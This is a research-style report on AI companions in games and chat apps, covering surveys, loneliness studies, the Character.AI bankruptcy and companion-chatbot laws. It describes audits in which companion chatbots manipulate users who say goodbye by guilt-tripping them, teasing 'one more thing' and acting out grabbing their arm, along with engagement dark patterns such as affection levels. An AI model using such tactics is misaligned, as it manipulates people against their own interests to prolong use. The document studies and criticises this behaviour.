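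Finally, averages can hide the players who matter most, those the companion manipulates. If it manipulates only 2 per cent of players, a study with 16 participants, like the one in Minecraft, has a 28 per cent chance of including any of them. With 150 participants the chance rises to 95 per cent, but two or three people are still too few to reveal a pattern. A company with millions of players could check whether those who play much longer with the companion also reach fewer of their goals and regret the time.

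## Companions in wide use: audits, surveys, court cases and law

Nobody seems to have published such a check for an ally in an action game. Most of the audits, surveys and court cases concern chat companions, apps such as Replika and Character.AI where talking to a character is the whole product. They matter for games because both kinds of companion increasingly have a memory of the user, a persona, a voice and rewards for coming back.

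*Is AI Game Companionship a False Need?* (Shenxiang, 2026) describes an AI teammate in the Chinese shooter *Peacekeeper Elite* that speaks with a celebrity's voice. The teammate follows orders, offers emotional support, and remembers between matches what the player likes to be called and how they fight. *BSide: Olivia Lin*, from the Chinese company miHoYo, has no complex missions and consists of the player's relationship with the character.

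Findings from chat apps should apply best to companions like these, and to moments between matches. They apply less well to an ally in a gunfight, because a player who stays for another round may simply want to keep playing.

### What companions reply when people say goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The language model GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and recorded the companion's reply to each goodbye.

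Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- claiming that the companion will suffer if the user leaves
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- acting out physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

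They found manipulation in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.AI, 13.5 per cent from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellbeing app. The paper's headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but some of the categories are debatable. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which friends often do too. We also can't tell from the audit why the companions replied this way. On several of the apps, users create the characters, so a reply may be possessive because the character's creator wanted that. It could also come from training that rewards engagement, as discussed in the previous section.

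In records from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations. If people say goodbye as often on the five apps with manipulative replies, they would get one in about 4 to 9 per cent of conversations. Heavy users would probably get more, because people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

### Do these replies work?

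The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

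| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) | Wish to criticise it to others (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
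| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer. The paper reports that they increased engagement by up to 14 times, a figure that is large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell hardly stayed at all. The largest increase in time was about 82 seconds. Some of the effect of the "one more thing" reply presumably arose because people had to send another message to hear what the one more thing was.

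The researchers' analysis suggests that people kept talking out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply and out of anger after the others, not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger led people to send more messages but not to spend more time in the conversation. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75 per cent of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. One offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though the companion had just grabbed them by the arm.

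The most worrying result for games is that people who read the most effective reply were not measurably keener to leave the app or criticise it than people who read an ordinary farewell. A squadmate could easily use the same hook by mentioning a hidden weapon just as the player logs off, and a company that watched only for complaints would not notice the problem.

However, the second experiment measured what people said they would do after reading someone else's chat. Its ordinary farewell was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the app that used it look worse and hidden a small penalty for the hook. Nobody followed users for months to see whether they really left.

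A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. So a companion doesn't need a long relationship with someone to delay them, at least with this tactic.

Interviews suggest that some companions make it hard to find a moment to say goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that ended every message with a question. One man told his companion that talking had made him feel better, and it immediately asked him to say more about the feeling. This is harder to judge than a plea not to leave, because he had found the earlier questions helpful.

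### Affection levels and daily rewards

A newer audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), covers features that chat apps have borrowed from games. The researchers examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they were in November 2025. One researcher followed a script through each app, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, and others marked what they saw in the recordings. They looked partly for *dark patterns*, designs that steer people's choices or control information to benefit the company at the user's expense.

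They recorded 276 instances. The ones closest to games were:

- **Relationship levels.** Linky, Paradot and Replika track the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".
- **Daily rewards.** The same three apps give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day.
- **Games of chance.** Linky has slot-machine games and lets users spend its currency on random draws of cards.
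- **Reasons to return.** All five apps nudge people to come back regularly, for instance through notifications or a character who says it was worried.

When the researchers also said they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters replied with sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go!"

These findings show what a new user is likely to see, but they do not measure how it affects anyone. The count also depends on judgement. Rauh and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether locking features behind a level was a dark pattern, understandably, since role-playing games have always done this. Unlocking a better sword and unlocking affection both give the player a reason to continue, but unlocking affection also teaches the player that the character will care more about them if they use the app more. Researchers have not yet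 tested whether levels that unlock affection keep people using the app longer, or make them regret the time more, than levels that unlock items.

### What surveys say about companion use

Surveys find that many people use AI for company, but the numbers depend heavily on what each survey counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of people using companion services in the tens of millions. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. That figure includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, so many of these people may never have used a companion app.

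The largest recent survey of young people, by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and was conducted online. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82 per cent had used AI to look something up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. The last figure could include people who had only tried a chatbot for company, so it does not mean that a third of young people have a lasting relationship with one.

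Young people's opinions of these companions varied widely by country. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent of Poles. In most countries, the most common rating was medium. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most users of AI companions also had human friends.

American teenagers reported much higher use in an earlier survey for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for children. Digital Journal reports that 72 per cent of the 1,060 respondents, aged 13 to 17, had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. A third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. But the most common reason for using one, given by 30 per cent, was entertainment.

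In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 51 per cent considered it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot. More considered it easy with friends (68 per cent) or parents (61 per cent), and fewer with psychologists (37 per cent), according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*.

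None of these figures separates out companions in games, so we can't use them to estimate how many players confide in a squadmate.

### Loneliness and the direction of cause

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warn that they cannot tell whether companions make people lonely. Companions may take up time that people would have spent with friends. Lonely people may also be more likely to try a companion, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may cause both loneliness and companion use.

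An invented example shows how misleading the link between companion use and loneliness could be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that companions have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people use a companion, and so do a quarter of the others, which makes 300 users. A third of the users are lonely, compared with 14 per cent of non-users. If the companions instead helped 20 of the lonely users to stop being lonely, 27 per cent of users would still be lonely, so a survey would make the companions look harmful even though they had helped.

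Experiments can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets a companion. In the last study of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also worked on, people who had just chatted with an AI companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in a control group. The researchers measured loneliness right after the chat, so the result is good evidence of short-term relief but no evidence of how people felt over the following month. They also tested their own chatbot rather than one sold by subscription.

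A longer trial suggests that companions are not unusually addictive for the average person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 participants either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. But the participants did not choose their activity, so the result may not apply to the people most drawn to companions.

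A companion can both help and manipulate the same person, who might feel less lonely after a chat but spend the whole evening on it because the companion kept pressing them to stay. The randomised comparison proposed in the previous section could test this if researchers also measured loneliness over several months.

### The Character.AI case

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of user-created characters. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that its maker faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as well as investigations by American states and foreign regulators. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

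There is little evidence that harmful design caused Character.AI's bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. This is the company's own explanation, and the lawsuits probably hurt its finances too, but high costs alone can bankrupt a chatbot company.

Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won its platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company also said Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's technology. A court hearing on the sale was due later in December.

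The sale shows that a companion's memories can pass to a new owner. It covers 21 million user accounts, and the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions to protect users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for bidders included none of them, though the court could still impose conditions when it approves the sale. If a game studio keeps a player's conversation with an AI squadmate about a bad day at school and later goes bankrupt, that conversation could also be sold.

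A lawsuit over harm is at first only an allegation. A trial can establish what a chatbot wrote to one person, what the company knew and whether it was legally responsible. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over internal documents that no outside audit could obtain. A settlement usually establishes much less, and bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company.

One death can prove that a danger is real and that a company should have guarded against it, but even a clear verdict would not show whether such harm affects one user in a thousand or one in ten million. To measure that, researchers would need records from all users, including those who were helped.

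### California's exception for video games

Most of the legal questions about a talking squadmate depend on whether it counts as a companion. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, describes an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that can meet a user's social needs. Signs of this include human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

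The law leaves out a bot that is a feature of a video game, but only if:

- its replies are limited to the game
- it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- it cannot keep up a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game

Legislators evidently added this exception during the bill's passage, since a California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that excluded only customer-service bots. According to the same analysis, one of the main duties of covered companies is to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

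Mara is a hypothetical AI squadmate in an online shooter. Mara follows spoken orders, remembers earlier matches and asks how the player's day was while the team waits for the next round. If the player mentions an exam, Mara asks the next evening how it went.

Mara almost certainly fails the conditions, because an exam has nothing to do with the game and Mara can keep talking about it. She would then count as a companion chatbot if she also meets the main definition, and she probably does, because she sounds human, provides company and remembers the player. Arguing that she is really there to fight wouldn't help the studio, because purpose does not decide whether a chatbot outside the exceptions is covered, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

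If the studio told its language model to discuss only the game, Mara might still fall outside the exception, because the conditions concern what the bot "cannot" do and players are good at talking language models out of their instructions. If players regularly got Mara to discuss their exams, the studio would have trouble arguing that she couldn't. A squadmate that chooses from a fixed list of combat lines would be much safer legally.

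It is harder to decide how Mara should respond when a player tells her they want to hurt themselves. If she replies "Let's focus on the match", she stays within the exception but does nothing for the player, and if she offers sympathy and advice, she is discussing self-harm. The best compromise may be for the game to display a fixed message with a crisis line, separate from Mara, though it is unclear from the wording of the exception whether that would count as discussing the topic.

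The exception can also exempt manipulative companions. Suppose the studio removes all the small talk, and Mara now answers every goodbye with "One more round, I found something you'll want to see". The exception would apply because this line is about the game, even though it uses the tactic that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The law would cover the friendlier Mara, who asks about the exam and lets the player go to bed. This is a poor result if the aim is to stop companions from keeping people playing, but it makes more sense if the legislators were mainly worried about vulnerable people confiding in chatbots.

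### Other ways to draw the line

New York's companion law, S-3008C, enacted earlier in 2025, focuses more on how a companion behaves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain the user's history and to start conversations unprompted. California's definition mentions neither and is therefore slightly broader. Mara does both, so removing her memory might matter more in New York than in California.

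China's rules come closest to regulating the companion's objective. Interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. As Shenxiang describes them, companies may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, induce emotional dependence or control users psychologically. After two continuous hours, they must remind users how long they have been using the service. The service must not produce content that flatters users excessively or encourages addiction. Shenxiang places many game companions in a grey area, because adding emotional banter or romance to keep players creates legal risk, while removing it leaves an assistant much like those of competitors.

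A ban on certain goals would be hard to enforce against a studio that never writes its goals down and keeps whichever version of Mara has the longest sessions. Regulators would have to look at how the studio chose between versions. The two-hour reminder is easier to check, though a player in the middle of a match may well ignore it.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibition applies even if Mara talks only about the game. But a regulator would struggle to show that keeping a player for an extra minute after a goodbye causes significant harm. The case would be stronger if the same tactic kept a child up until three in the morning every night.

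*Large Language Lovers* (2026) cites an inquiry into companion chatbots that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened in September 2025. The agency can use an inquiry to ask companies how they test their characters and what they measure when they choose between versions, which outside audits of goodbyes and daily rewards cannot reveal. An inquiry does not create rules or establish that a company broke the law.
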